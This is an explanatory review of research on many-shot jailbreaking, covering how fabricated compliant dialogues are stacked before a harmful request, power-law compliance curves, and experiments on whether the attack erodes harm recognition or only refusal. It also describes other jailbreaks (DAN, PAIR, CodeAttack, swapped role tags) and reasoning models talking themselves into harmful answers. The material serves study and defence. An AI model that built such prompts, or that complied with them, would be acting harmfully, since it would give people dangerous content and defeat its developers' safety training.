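# Many-shot jailbreaking and whether it changes a model's recognition of harm or only its refusal

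## What many-shot jailbreaking is, and what it might change in a model

Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack on chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker writes a long prompt full of invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful requests, and puts a real harmful request at the end. The model would refuse that request if it were sent alone, but tends to answer it after enough dialogues. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, using hundreds of dialogues on the most widely used commercial models of the time.

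The attack doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set by training), so any change happens while the model reads the prompt. The nature of that change is still disputed. The model may stop recognizing the final request as harmful, or it may still recognize the harm and answer anyway. We can't tell which happened from the output alone, because the model gives a harmful answer in both cases.

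### How a chat model reads a conversation

A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. It receives a conversation as a single string, with role tags that show where each message starts and who sent it. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes the usual roles. System messages set the terms of the conversation, and the model learns in training to treat them as authoritative. User messages can contain anything, including typos, rudeness and harmful requests. Assistant messages are the model's own, and in training they usually show it being helpful within its safety limits. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once.

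The model's only record of its earlier replies is the text in its context window marked with the assistant tag, so anyone who can write the whole prompt can include replies the model never gave. Consumer chat apps do not allow this, so the plain form of the attack needs the developer API, as Anil and colleagues point out.

Chat models learn to refuse after they have learned to predict text. Developers train them on sample conversations with good replies (supervised fine-tuning), then reward replies that a rater scores highly (reinforcement learning). Refusal means both declining to answer and the internal signal that produces this behavior. Harm recognition is the model's judgment, stated or internal, that a request is harmful, whether or not it then refuses.

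In ordinary use, recognizing harm and refusing mostly go together. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tests this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using harmful and harmless prompts in both alarming and plain wording, with 120 prompts for each combination. The model refused every harmful prompt, even after the researchers removed the alarming words. It refused 8% of the plainly worded harmless prompts, but 59% of the harmless ones that sounded dangerous. An internal measure of harm averaged only 0.23 on these dangerous-sounding harmless prompts, against 0.98 on harmful ones, so many of the refusals look like refusals without any recognition of harm.

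A model can also recognize that a request is harmful and still answer it. *Self-Jailbreaking*, a 2025 paper, uses its title to name one such failure in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The working shows that the model understands the request is harmful but then talks itself into answering.

The attack also relies on in-context learning, in which examples in the prompt change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. A model given a list of English words with their French translations, then one more English word, will reply in French without being told that the task is translation. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), from Google DeepMind, reports significant gains on a wide variety of harmless tasks when the number of examples rises from a handful to hundreds or thousands.

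### From a few examples to hundreds

A many-shot prompt has this structure:

$$[q_1, a_1, q_2, a_2, \dots, q_n, a_n, q^*]$$

Each $q_i$ is a harmful request and each $a_i$ is an answer that complies with it. One such pair is a shot. The last item, $q^*$, is the target request, which the attacker wants answered. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company's public summary of the research, gives an example of a shot in which a user asks how to pick a lock and the assistant gladly agrees and starts with the tools. The target in this example is a far more dangerous question. The model still refuses after one or a handful of these dialogues, but it answered by the time the prompt contained 256, the most the researchers tested.

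The idea of misleading a model with examples in the prompt predates the long prompts. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) lists "Few-shot Hacking" in a taxonomy of jailbreaks and defines it as an input with several examples designed to mislead the model. Its example is a sentiment task with swapped labels, where a kind sentence is labeled negative and a misogynistic one positive. These labels corrupt the task, but the prompt doesn't show an assistant agreeing to do anything harmful.

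Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the dialogues a few months later with their In-Context Attack, described in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. They used between 1 and 20 shots. In the paper's revised text, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get a compliant answer) on Vicuna-7B, an open model, rose from 1% with no attack to 8% with one shot and 87% with ten. On GPT-4, it rose from 0% to 46% with ten shots and 81% with twenty. The open models had context windows of 4,096 tokens, which the researchers filled at 15 shots, or at 10 for Llama-2 because its long system message took up part of the space.

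Context windows then grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to 1,000,000 or more for some models by April 2024, according to Anthropic's summary. Anthropic published the attack that month, after briefing other developers. On Claude 2.0, Anil and colleagues found that five shots did nothing and 256 worked consistently. Together with the GPT-4 figures, this suggests that the number of shots an attack needs depends heavily on the model. Anthropic describes many-shot jailbreaking as a special case of in-context learning, partly because improvement on harmless tasks also follows a power law as examples are added.

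Anil and colleagues measured several behaviours under the name "many-shot jailbreaking". Some tests used harmful requests, such as for help with weapons or disinformation. Another used harmless questions and counted how often the model insulted the user. A rise in insults is a failure of safety training, but it can't show that the model's recognition of harmful requests has changed, because the prompt ends with a harmless question.

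Many-shot jailbreaking still works on some models, though no longer on all. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that harmfulness rises with the number of shots in unmodified open models, and rises sharply between 8 and 32 shots in Llama-3.1-8B. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) tested four models with up to 128 examples and found that OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B complied at a low rate throughout.

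### Four things the examples could change

The most worrying possibility is that the dialogues change the judgment itself. After reading hundreds of exchanges in which harmful requests get ordinary, helpful answers, the model would no longer class the target request as harmful. Some evidence suggests that internal judgments can move this far. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked mainly on Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They found a pattern in its internal activations that separated the ethical answers to yes/no questions from the unethical ones. The pattern flipped when they put a short conversation before the questions that declared an "opposite day" and gave two reversed answers. They cautioned that the pattern may have tracked which answer the model took to be the expected one, and only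 happened to line up with ethics until the instructions changed.

Or many-shot jailbreaking could weaken only the disposition to refuse, so that the model still registers the target request as harmful but doesn't refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found this with certain jailbreaks, which reduced the internal signals of refusal but left the model's internal sense of harm largely in place. The study tested persuasion, prompt templates and optimised strings of characters, but not many-shot prompts, so the result may not carry over to them. *HARC* (2026) measures both signals under three other attacks and finds a different pattern for each. DAN, a role-play prompt, suppresses refusal but not the harm signal. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, pushes the harm signal below zero while refusal stays active. CodeAttack,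 which presents the request as a programming task, suppresses both.

Another idea is that the examples change who the assistant is. The prompt amounts to a long script in which an assistant character helps with anything, and the model continues the script in character. Most role-play jailbreaks name the persona, but here the model has to infer it from the examples. Ackerman and Panickssery write that the model responds as if it were the "fake" assistant. Some of Lampinen and colleagues' results point toward this explanation. They could shift a model's internal patterns by replaying a conversation written by a different model, as though the model under study had taken part in it. A science-fiction story had a much weaker effect when its framing made clear that it was a story. This is roughly what one would expect if the model were picking up a role from its own apparent past behaviour.

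The last account is that safety training may become less effective as the context gets longer, whatever the context contains. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*. They filled context windows of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful dialogues, harmless dialogues, repeated examples and meaningless filler, and found that length mattered more than content. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) also concludes that length alone, even when the text is entirely benign, is a main cause of weaker safety behaviour.

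### Telling the accounts apart

Three simple tests could in principle distinguish between these accounts: asking the model whether the target request is harmful, replacing the harmful dialogues with harmless text, and adding a warning.

| What changes | Asked whether the target request is harmful | Harmless text replaces the harmful dialogues | A warning is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judgment of harm | Says "yes" less often as shots increase | Compliance does not rise | Little effect from a bare reminder to refuse harmful requests |
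| Only the disposition to refuse | Says "yes" as often as before | Compliance rises only if harmless dialogues also teach a habit of complying; plain prose does nothing | Large effect, since the model still knows what the warning applies to |
| The character of the assistant | Answers as the character would | Harmless dialogues make compliance less likely; plain prose does nothing | Large effect if it changes which assistant the model takes itself to be |
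| The hold of safety training over long contexts | Says "yes", with more errors in any long context | Compliance rises about as much as with harmful dialogues of equal length | Works best close to the target request |

All of these tests are harder to interpret in practice. The first resembles one by Zhao and colleagues, who asked their models "Could this user prompt cause harm?" directly after the request. In a many-shot prompt, that question would follow hundreds of replies that open by agreeing. A model might say yes only because it has picked up that habit, and its answer would look like intact harm recognition. A model playing a character who helps with anything causes a similar problem, because it could call the request harmless, or admit that it is harmful and help anyway. Researchers therefore have good reason to examine internal signals as well, where they can measure directions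 for harmfulness and refusal separately.

Published results on harmless text conflict. In the Llama models that Kim and colleagues tested, harmless dialogues worked as well as harmful ones or better, as the length account predicts. But their prompts also included an instruction that assigned the model a "Secret Role", and the models were much more resistant when a safe instruction replaced it. So length may have been strengthening another jailbreak. Dai and Patel used no such instruction in their basic set-up and found that content mattered in all four of their models. Adding harmless dialogues to harmful ones lowered compliance in two models, made no significant difference in a third and raised it very slightly in the fourth. They suggest that in the first two the harmless dialogues reinforce a "helpful and harmless" persona, which fits the character account. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal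 Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) generalizes the idea by treating harmful examples as evidence for a harmful mode of answering and benign ones as evidence against it. But a mode of answering need not be a character, and a loss of refusal that depends on the evidence in the prompt would fit about as well.

When Anil and colleagues placed cautionary text before and after a 205-shot prompt, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 2%. This doesn't establish that the model had recognised the harm all along and only needed a reminder to act on it. The model may have lost that recognition and regained it because the warning about jailbreaking gave it a new reason to class the prompt as an attack. The result does rule out the strongest version of the judgment account, in which the dialogues erase the distinction between harmful and harmless requests so completely that a few sentences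 of text cannot restore it.

These accounts can also be true together. A model could adopt a permissive character while its safety training also has less effect because the prompt is long, and the contribution of each could differ between 10 shots and 200. The character account also overlaps with the account in which the model loses only its refusal, because the character could know that a request is harmful and comply because it doesn't care.

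### Why the answer matters for defence

If a model still recognizes harm during the attack, developers can use that recognition in their defenses. Zhao and colleagues built a monitor, Latent Guard, that uses the model's internal harm signal to flag a request even when the model is about to answer it. Across several jailbreaks, it performed about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model fine-tuned to detect unsafe content. Reminders to refuse harmful requests also depend on this recognition, because a model can follow them only if it can still tell which requests are harmful.

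If the dialogues change the judgment, both defences fail when the attack succeeds. The monitor would detect little harm in those prompts, so they would appear safe. Lampinen and colleagues raise this problem for internal monitors in general, because a direction that represents one thing at the start of a conversation may not represent the same thing at the end. Developers would then need a check that does not share the model's context, such as a separate classifier that receives the target request without the hundreds of dialogues before it.

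## How compliance grows with the number of examples

Anil and colleagues, who introduced the attack, published the fullest measurements of how compliance grows with the number of examples. They tested models from 2023 that developers have since replaced, so their percentages are a poor guide to today's products. But a later team found curves of the same shape in a newer open model.

### The three test sets

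Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0. For the malicious-use set, the researchers started from the usage policies of large AI developers and had a model write about 10,000 questions, in four categories, that would violate them. Anthropic had trained this model to follow instructions but not to be harmless, so it could also write the compliant answers used in the prompts. To score the replies, the researchers showed Claude 2.0 about a dozen labelled examples and had it sort refusals from potentially harmful answers. Its classifications matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test cases.

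The personality set contains yes/no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. A model fails when it answers as a person with the trait would. The insult set pairs 568 ordinary questions (one is about Cantonese opera) with abusive replies, and a model fails when it is rude to the user.

Like the insult set, the personality set can't test whether a model recognizes harmful requests, because the harm lies in the answer. High scores on it might be weak evidence that the model can still make some moral distinctions. If the malevolent answer is "yes" to some questions and "no" to others, a model that reliably picks it must still be able to tell it from the decent one. But a model could keep this ability to judge answers even if it no longer recognized harmful requests.

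### Compliance rates

On the malicious-use set, Claude 2.0 complied with harmful requests at these rates, to the nearest percent:

| Shots | Violent or hateful content | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

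Compliance showed no sign of levelling off even with the longest prompts, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. It differed a good deal by category. From 32 shots onward, compliance was lower for requests for violent or hateful content than for the others, and at 205 shots Claude 2.0 still refused most of these requests.

The number of examples needed depends on the kind of request. On the insult set, about 8 shots were enough to make the model rude more than half the time, and 256 took it past 90%. The published rates for malicious-use requests stop at 205 shots, where between 39% and 73% succeeded, depending on the category. The headline result from Anil and colleagues, no effect at 5 shots and consistent success at 256, therefore slightly oversimplifies the data, since the first part fits the malicious-use requests better and the second fits the insults better.

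At 8 shots, compliance is over 50% on the set with harmless questions and about 1% on the set with harmful requests. A plausible reason is that the examples only have to overcome the model's ordinary politeness when a question is harmless, but must also overcome its learned tendency to refuse when a request is harmful.

The researchers tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on the psychopathy questions, and around 128 shots were enough for all of them to adopt the harmful behaviour. With enough shots, every model gave the psychopathic answer close to 100% of the time. The researchers left out Google's models because Google didn't expose the token probabilities needed for the rest of the analysis. These results don't show that all five models would have complied with harmful requests after 128 shots. With that many shots, Claude 2.0 reached nearly 100% on the personality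 questions but only 29% to 64% on the malicious uses.

### The power law

At low numbers of shots, the count of successful attacks stays at or near zero, so it is a poor way to track the attack's progress. The researchers therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. A lower NLL means the model is more likely to give that answer.

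For the measurement, the model reads a long prompt of harmful questions and answers once. For each answer, the researchers add up the negative log probabilities that the model gave to its tokens, given all the text before them. The first answer has no examples before it, the second has one, and so on, so a single reading yields a value for every number of shots up to the length of the prompt. The researchers then average these values over many prompts with different questions.

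Anil and colleagues found that the average follows a power law in the number of shots, $n$:

$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

$C$ sets the curve's starting height. If $K$ is zero, $C$ is the NLL after one shot, so a large $C$ means that the harmful answer starts out very unlikely. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the NLL falls as shots accumulate. $K$ is the floor that the NLL approaches as the prompt gets longer.

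With $K = 0$, taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log \text{NLL}(n) = \log C - \alpha \log n$$

This is a straight line with intercept $\log C$ and slope $-\alpha$ on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes. If $K$ is positive, the line flattens out. The measured curves for the five models became straight only once the prompt contained enough shots.

With the invented values $C = 20$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, the law gives an NLL of 20 divided by the square root of the number of shots.

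| Shots | NLL | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | about 2 in a billion |
| 4 | 10 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 16 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 64 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 256 | 1.25 | 29% |

Each fourfold increase in shots halves the NLL but multiplies the probability of the answer by a different amount. Going from 1 shot to 4 makes the answer about 22,000 times likelier, but a test on a few hundred requests would still almost certainly record no successes. Going from 64 shots to 256 makes it less than four times likelier, yet this is where the attack would appear to start working. An apparent threshold in the success rate can therefore come from a fall in NLL that began with the first example.

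Changing each of the three constants protects a model differently. If a defender doubles $C$ to 40, the attacker needs 1,024 shots to bring the NLL down to 1.25, four times as many as before, but can still reach it. If the defender instead halves $\alpha$ to 0.25, the NLL at 256 shots is 5 rather than 1.25, and the attacker would need 65,536 shots to reach 1.25. Raising $K$ to 1 would cap the probability at 37% for a prompt of any length. This is why Anil and colleagues argue that a lasting fix must reduce the slope ($\alpha$) or raise the floor ($K$), and why later work on training against the attack focuses on which constant changes.

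The formula is a good description over the range that they measured, though probably not the last word. It breaks down at zero shots, where $n^{-\alpha}$ is infinite. In an appendix the researchers try a bounded version:

$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha} + K$$

The extra constant $n_c$ is roughly the number of shots it takes before the power law sets in. With this constant, the formula gives a finite value at zero shots, and it fitted the psychopathy questions well even at small $n$. It may fit better simply because it has one more constant to adjust.

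### Why the likelihood of one answer is not a compliance rate

The NLL measures how unlikely a model is to give one fixed answer, but the model can comply in many other words. On malicious uses with up to 64 shots, Claude 2.0's NLL was between roughly 400 and 560. The values are this high because the researchers summed the NLL over every token of answers that could run to several sentences. An NLL of 400 corresponds to a probability with more than 170 zeros after the decimal point. Yet at 64 shots the same model complied with 14% to 37% of harmful requests, using different words from the fixed answers.

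It helps to split the quantity in two. The probability of a particular compliant answer $a^*$ is the probability that the model complies at all, multiplied by the probability that it picks these words if it does comply. In logarithms:

$$\text{NLL}(a^*) = -\log P(\text{comply}) - \log P(a^* \mid \text{comply})$$

The first term is the one that matters for safety, and it is small. Even if the examples raised the chance of compliance from one in a billion to certainty, the total would fall by only about 21. Any further fall must come from the second term, as the model gets better at predicting the answers' length, numbered steps and tone. A single model wrote all the answers, so they have much of their style in common. A falling curve for long answers may therefore partly, or even mostly, reflect the model learning to imitate that style.

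The personality questions don't have this problem. Their answers are just yes or no, so the second term is almost zero and the NLL converts directly into a probability. Their curves also follow a power law, so imitation of style can't be the whole reason for the pattern.

Averaging also distorts the results, because a few questions that the model almost always refuses can keep the average NLL high while it complies with much of the rest. For example, if a model gives the harmful answer to one yes/no question 90% of the time and to another once in a billion times, the average rate is 45%. The average NLL is about 10.4, which would correspond to a rate of about 1 in 33,000.

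Ackerman and Panickssery call the NLL a proxy for the chance that a model will break its safety training, and they check it by having other models judge the text it writes. They average the NLL over the tokens of an answer instead of summing it, so their values are near 1, while those of Anil and colleagues are in the hundreds. On one of their sets of harmful questions, they estimate that jailbreaks begin at an NLL of around 1.0. This threshold applies to that set and that model, and it would be different for answers with more or less predictable wording.

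### The same law on harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues tested the link with in-context learning by measuring how the NLL of the correct answer fell as the number of examples grew on six question-answering datasets unrelated to harm, including trivia, commonsense and logical reasoning. The NLL followed a power law on all six datasets.

These tests used the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, before the training that turned it into an assistant. So the power law doesn't depend on safety training or on the examples having anything to override. It also held for the insult set, where the final question is innocent. The exponents were similar across the four categories of malicious use, even though their content was very different.

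This is decent evidence that jailbreaking is related to in-context learning, but it doesn't show that the two share a mechanism. Many processes produce power laws, and a formula with three adjustable constants will fit a lot of smooth, falling curves. The paper claims only "some evidence" for the link. It also derives mathematically how simple attention circuits could generate power laws, but doesn't test whether such circuits operate in Claude.

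In harmless tasks such as answering trivia questions, the model has no harmful request to judge, yet its curve has the same form as the jailbreaking curve. The form of the jailbreaking curve is therefore not evidence that the model is getting worse at judging harm.

### Larger models and changed formatting

If the attack is a form of in-context learning, models that learn better from examples should be easier to attack. The researchers compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, and found that larger ones tended to need fewer examples for the same chance of success. The larger models had larger exponents, so each additional example had a larger effect. In its public summary, Anthropic calls this particularly concerning because larger models could also do the most damage.

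An appendix complicates the picture. There Anil and colleagues fit models with up to 52 billion parameters, from an older family than Claude 2.0, on two standard benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The best fit had separate terms for the number of examples $n$ and the size of the model $N$:

$$\text{NLL}(n, N) = C_n\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha_n} + C_N\left(1 + \frac{N}{N_c}\right)^{-\alpha_N}$$

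In this form, the second term shrinks as $N$ grows, so a larger model has a lower floor, but the exponent $\alpha_n$ is the same at every size. The larger model gives better answers at any number of examples but doesn't learn from them any faster. This form didn't fit the psychopathy questions. The effect of size on the speed of in-context learning therefore seems to depend on the task and perhaps the model family, and the result for Claude 2.0 may not always hold.

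The researchers tested how much the attack relies on the exact tags that mark who is speaking. On the insult set, they swapped the user and assistant tags, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". All three changes moved the intercept but left the slope about the same. If anything, the changed prompts worked slightly better. The researchers guess that the unfamiliar tags took the model outside the kind of conversation its safety training covered. If so, some of the protection is tied to the normal chat format, which affects where the curve starts but hardly changes how fast the model learns from examples.

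They also examined how a model represents unfamiliar tags. At each token, a model computes a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations at the user tags and at the assistant tags across 1,000 conversations, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that points from "user" to "assistant". In other conversations, they replaced the tags with unrelated words, such as "banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant, and measured how closely the activations at those words aligned with this direction. Over the first few exchanges, the activations at each word shifted toward the role it stood for. This happened even when the researchers removed the opening user message, so that the conversation began with "orange" and the model initially had the two roles reversed.

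So a model can work out which speaker is the assistant from the dialogue alone, after only a handful of exchanges. The explanation that the examples change the assistant's character depends on an ability like this. But the experiment was about the speakers' roles, and didn't measure whether the model's idea of the assistant's character had changed or whether the model still recognized harm.

### Replications and newer models

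Part of the original team used separate code to repeat the attack on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests with its own scoring rules. With 128 shots, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of the 200 requests. The best result HarmBench had reported for that model was 2%, from the request-rewriting attack PAIR. GPT-4 judged the answers and counted one only if it showed the requested behaviour or clearly attempted it. This is arguably a stricter test than whether the model refused, and may be one reason why 31% is toward the low end of the same model's 29% to 64% range on the malicious-use set at 128 shots.

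The team calls this an unofficial attempt at replication, which is fair, since it was done in-house. It also warns against treating the categories with the lowest success rates as safe, because they had the fewest requests in HarmBench and so supplied the fewest example dialogues. The paper gives its trends without error bars, and its main experiments are hard for outsiders to repeat because they use Anthropic's own code, data and models.

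Ackerman and Panickssery checked this result on an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used up to 48 shots, adding two at a time, and averaged over 100 target questions. The negative log-likelihood of the jailbroken answer again fell along a power law. Panickssery also co-wrote the original paper, so the two teams overlap, but anyone can download the model and run the test.

Compliance does not always rise steadily with the number of examples. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) found in *PANDAS* that adding examples did not always make the attack more successful on open models of around 8 billion parameters, perhaps because small models make poorer use of long contexts or because developers had by then trained some of them against such attacks. A power law can't describe a success rate that rises and then drops, since under the law the NLL only falls or levels off. Extrapolating from short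 prompts to much longer ones is therefore risky, at least for small models.

Developers have published less about many-shot jailbreaking on their newer models. Anthropic wrote in April 2024 that it had put some mitigations in place and was looking into others for the Claude 3 models, but it gave no many-shot figures for those models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report released alongside the model, describes a wide range of safety evaluations, including "new, higher-difficulty assessments" of the model's safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). A limited search, mainly of Anthropic's publications, found no many-shot results on current models, though other developers or government institutes may well have some. For now, the most recent curves come from academic work on open models, such as Dai and Patel's.

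### What the curves can show

The curves are good evidence that compliance under many-shot prompts behaves like ordinary in-context learning. Compliance increases gradually with the number of examples, following a rule that also holds for trivia questions, and in the Claude 2.0 family it increases faster in larger models. But the curves can't distinguish between the four accounts of what has changed inside the model.

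Take the judgment account and the refusal account. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model first decides whether a request is harmful and then decides whether to answer. Let $h$ be the chance that it classes the target request as harmful, and $r$ the chance that it refuses a request it has classed that way. If it always answers requests that it considers harmless, then

$$P(\text{comply}) = 1 - h\,r$$

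A model complies with 50% of requests if it always recognizes harm ($h = 1$) but refuses only half the time ($r = 0.5$), or if it recognizes harm only half the time ($h = 0.5$) and always refuses when it does ($r = 1$). Weaker recognition can produce any compliance curve that weaker refusal can, and vice versa. Real models may not recognize harm and refuse in two separate steps, but overlap between the steps would make the two explanations even harder to tell apart by observing behaviour.

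The character account also predicts a gradual rise, because each added dialogue is more evidence about what sort of assistant is speaking. Even a sudden change of character would fit the published averages. If the model switched at different points for different requests, such as 20 shots for one and 90 for another, the average over several hundred requests would still rise smoothly.

Prompt length is the other confounder, because every added shot makes the prompt longer. If safety training simply became less effective as the context grew, compliance would also rise with the number of shots. To separate the two effects, researchers have to hold the prompt length fixed and change what the examples contain.

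## Experiments that vary what the examples contain

A model could learn from a many-shot prompt that the assistant complies with whatever the user asks. If so, harmless examples, such as a cooking question with a helpful answer, should weaken refusal as much as harmful ones do. Or the model could learn that the assistant complies with harmful requests in particular. It can learn this only from harmful examples, and only if it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

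Researchers can keep the number of examples the same and replace harmful ones with harmless ones. If the model then complies with fewer harmful requests, it must be distinguishing between the two kinds of examples, though not necessarily by judging harm.

### Replacing harmful examples with harmless ones

Dai and Patel compared three hypotheses about $P$, the chance that a model complies with a harmful target request after $N_h$ harmful examples and $N_b$ harmless ones.

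- **Total count:** $P = f(N_h + N_b)$. Every example of an assistant complying has the same effect.
- **Harmful count:** $P = f(N_h)$. The model already answers harmless questions, so further examples of this make no difference.
- **Joint count:** $P = f(N_h, N_b)$. Both kinds matter, but not equally. Harmless examples could raise compliance (amplification) or lower it (dilution).

The researchers tested four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. The harmful examples came from RedTeam-2K, a public collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from UltraChat, a set of general conversations. A version of GPT-OSS-20B that no longer refuses requests wrote the answers to both, which should have kept their style similar. The researchers presented the examples as earlier turns in the conversation, with the harmless ones first, and cut each to 2,000 characters.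 They then sent the models 1,404 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, each twice with different random examples.

The first experiment used prompts with 4 to 128 examples, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were harmful. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance generally rose with the harmful share, and at every prompt size a chi-squared test rejected the hypothesis that only the total number of examples matters. GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied, whatever the harmful share. Its compliance still differed significantly between mixes at 8, 32, 64 and 128 examples, but with 2,808 answers for each mix, even a very small difference can be statistically significant.

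These rates count every answer that was not a refusal, whether or not it was harmful. Dai and Patel used WildGuard, a safety classifier, with its verdict on the request fixed as "harmful", to judge only whether the answer was a refusal. A vague or useless answer therefore counts as compliance, and so does one in which the model recognizes the danger and offers general safety information without declining. Even with no examples in the prompt, the compliance rate was 34% for Llama, 22% for Gemma, 16% for OLMo and 10% for GPT-OSS-20B. Some of those answers were probably innocuous. The mixes can still be compared, since the same judge scored all of them.

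### Adding harmless examples to harmful ones

Next, Dai and Patel fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. They fitted the results with a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of complying. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures the effect of the harmless examples. It should be about zero if only harmful examples matter, positive under amplification and negative under dilution.

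If the logarithms are natural, as is usual in this kind of model, adding $N_b$ harmless examples multiplies the odds by $(N_b + 1)^{\beta_2}$. For Llama, with 32 harmless examples, that is

$$33^{-0.178} \approx 0.54$$

So if Llama had complied with half of the harmful requests before, it would now comply with about 35%. (With base-10 logarithms the factor would be 0.76.) The same calculation for all four models gives:

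| Model | $\beta_2$ | Effect of 32 harmless examples on the odds of complying |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | × 1.12 |

The position of the examples does not explain the dilution in Llama and Gemma, because the harmful examples stayed directly before the target request however many harmless ones the researchers put ahead of them. Compliance also fell as the prompts grew longer, whereas a simple length effect would have raised it. This supports the account in which the examples change the assistant's character.

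OLMo fits the harmful-count hypothesis. Its non-significant result doesn't prove that the effect is zero, but the regression used about 42,000 answers, so any effect is likely to be small. The amplification in GPT-OSS-20B is also small. Multiplying the odds by 1.12 raises a 10% compliance rate to about 11%. Dai and Patel guess, without direct evidence, that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to resist harmful many-shot prompts but not mixed ones.

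### The same model at different stages of training

The Allen Institute for AI publishes versions of its OLMo model from several stages of training, which let Dai and Patel repeat the experiment on a version that had completed only supervised fine-tuning. They also tested the next version, which had then gone through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. The final model was trained further with reinforcement learning.

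Harmless examples raised compliance in the earliest of the three versions. Its $\beta_2$ was +0.092, so 32 harmless examples would multiply the odds of complying with a harmful request by about 1.4. After DPO the coefficient was −0.011, which is not significantly different from zero. The final stage, reinforcement learning, lowered compliance overall but hardly changed the coefficient.

What a model learns from the examples depends partly on its training. Before DPO, OLMo behaved somewhat as if it were learning that the assistant complies in general. After DPO, only harmful examples had a detectable effect. This doesn't necessarily mean that DPO taught the model to recognize harm, because the earlier version may have recognized harmful requests just as well but had a tendency to refuse that any helpful examples, even harmless ones, could weaken.

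The paper's abstract calls preference optimization the "critical training stage", and its discussion of the results calls DPO "the essential stage". The discussion's closing summary says only that the change coincides with preference optimization. The evidence comes from one model family, and the paper does not determine whether harm and general helpfulness became more separate inside the model.

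### Whether the models respond to harm or to topic

Harmful examples might work better simply because they resemble the target request. A question about fraud has more in common with another question about crime than with one about cooking. A model that weighted examples by similarity would produce most of the results so far without judging harm at all.

Dai and Patel tried to rule this out with two other sets of harmless examples. The first came from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models may wrongly refuse because they are close to dangerous topics. For the second, a language model rewrote the harmful examples as safe requests with the same general sentence structure, so that a request for instructions to build a weapon became one for instructions to build a PC.

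The main pattern held for Llama, OLMo and Gemma with both sets. With 16 or more examples, the statistical contrast between harmful and harmless examples was stronger with the rewritten requests than with the UltraChat conversations. This is good evidence that sentence structure doesn't explain the contrast, because if it did, matching the structure should have weakened the contrast.

The OR-Bench results are less conclusive. In Llama, the difference between the mixes was much smaller in short prompts when the harmless examples came from OR-Bench. With 8 examples, the p-value rose from about $10^{-62}$ to $10^{-15}$, which is still highly significant. Perhaps Llama treated some of these harmless but alarming requests as partly harmful. GPT-OSS-20B showed no significant difference at any prompt size with these requests. The evidence that it tells harmful examples from harmless ones is therefore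 weak, although it rarely complied anyway.

Anil and colleagues at Anthropic had already varied the topic of the examples while keeping them all harmful. They asked Claude 2.0 questions from their "deception" category after examples from other categories. The attack failed when all the examples came from "discrimination", but it worked about as well as with deception examples when they came from every category except deception.

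In the second result, the model must have generalized from several kinds of harmful request to deception, which none of the examples were about, so similarity of topic can't explain it. But the first result shows that the kind of harmful example still matters. If each example simply taught "the assistant answers harmful requests", discrimination examples should have worked too. A model that had seen only one kind of request may have learned a narrower rule, such as "this assistant expresses prejudice".

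A mismatch in format may also partly explain the failure with discrimination examples. In the samples the paper prints, the discrimination answer is a short essay, while the deception answer is a numbered list of steps.

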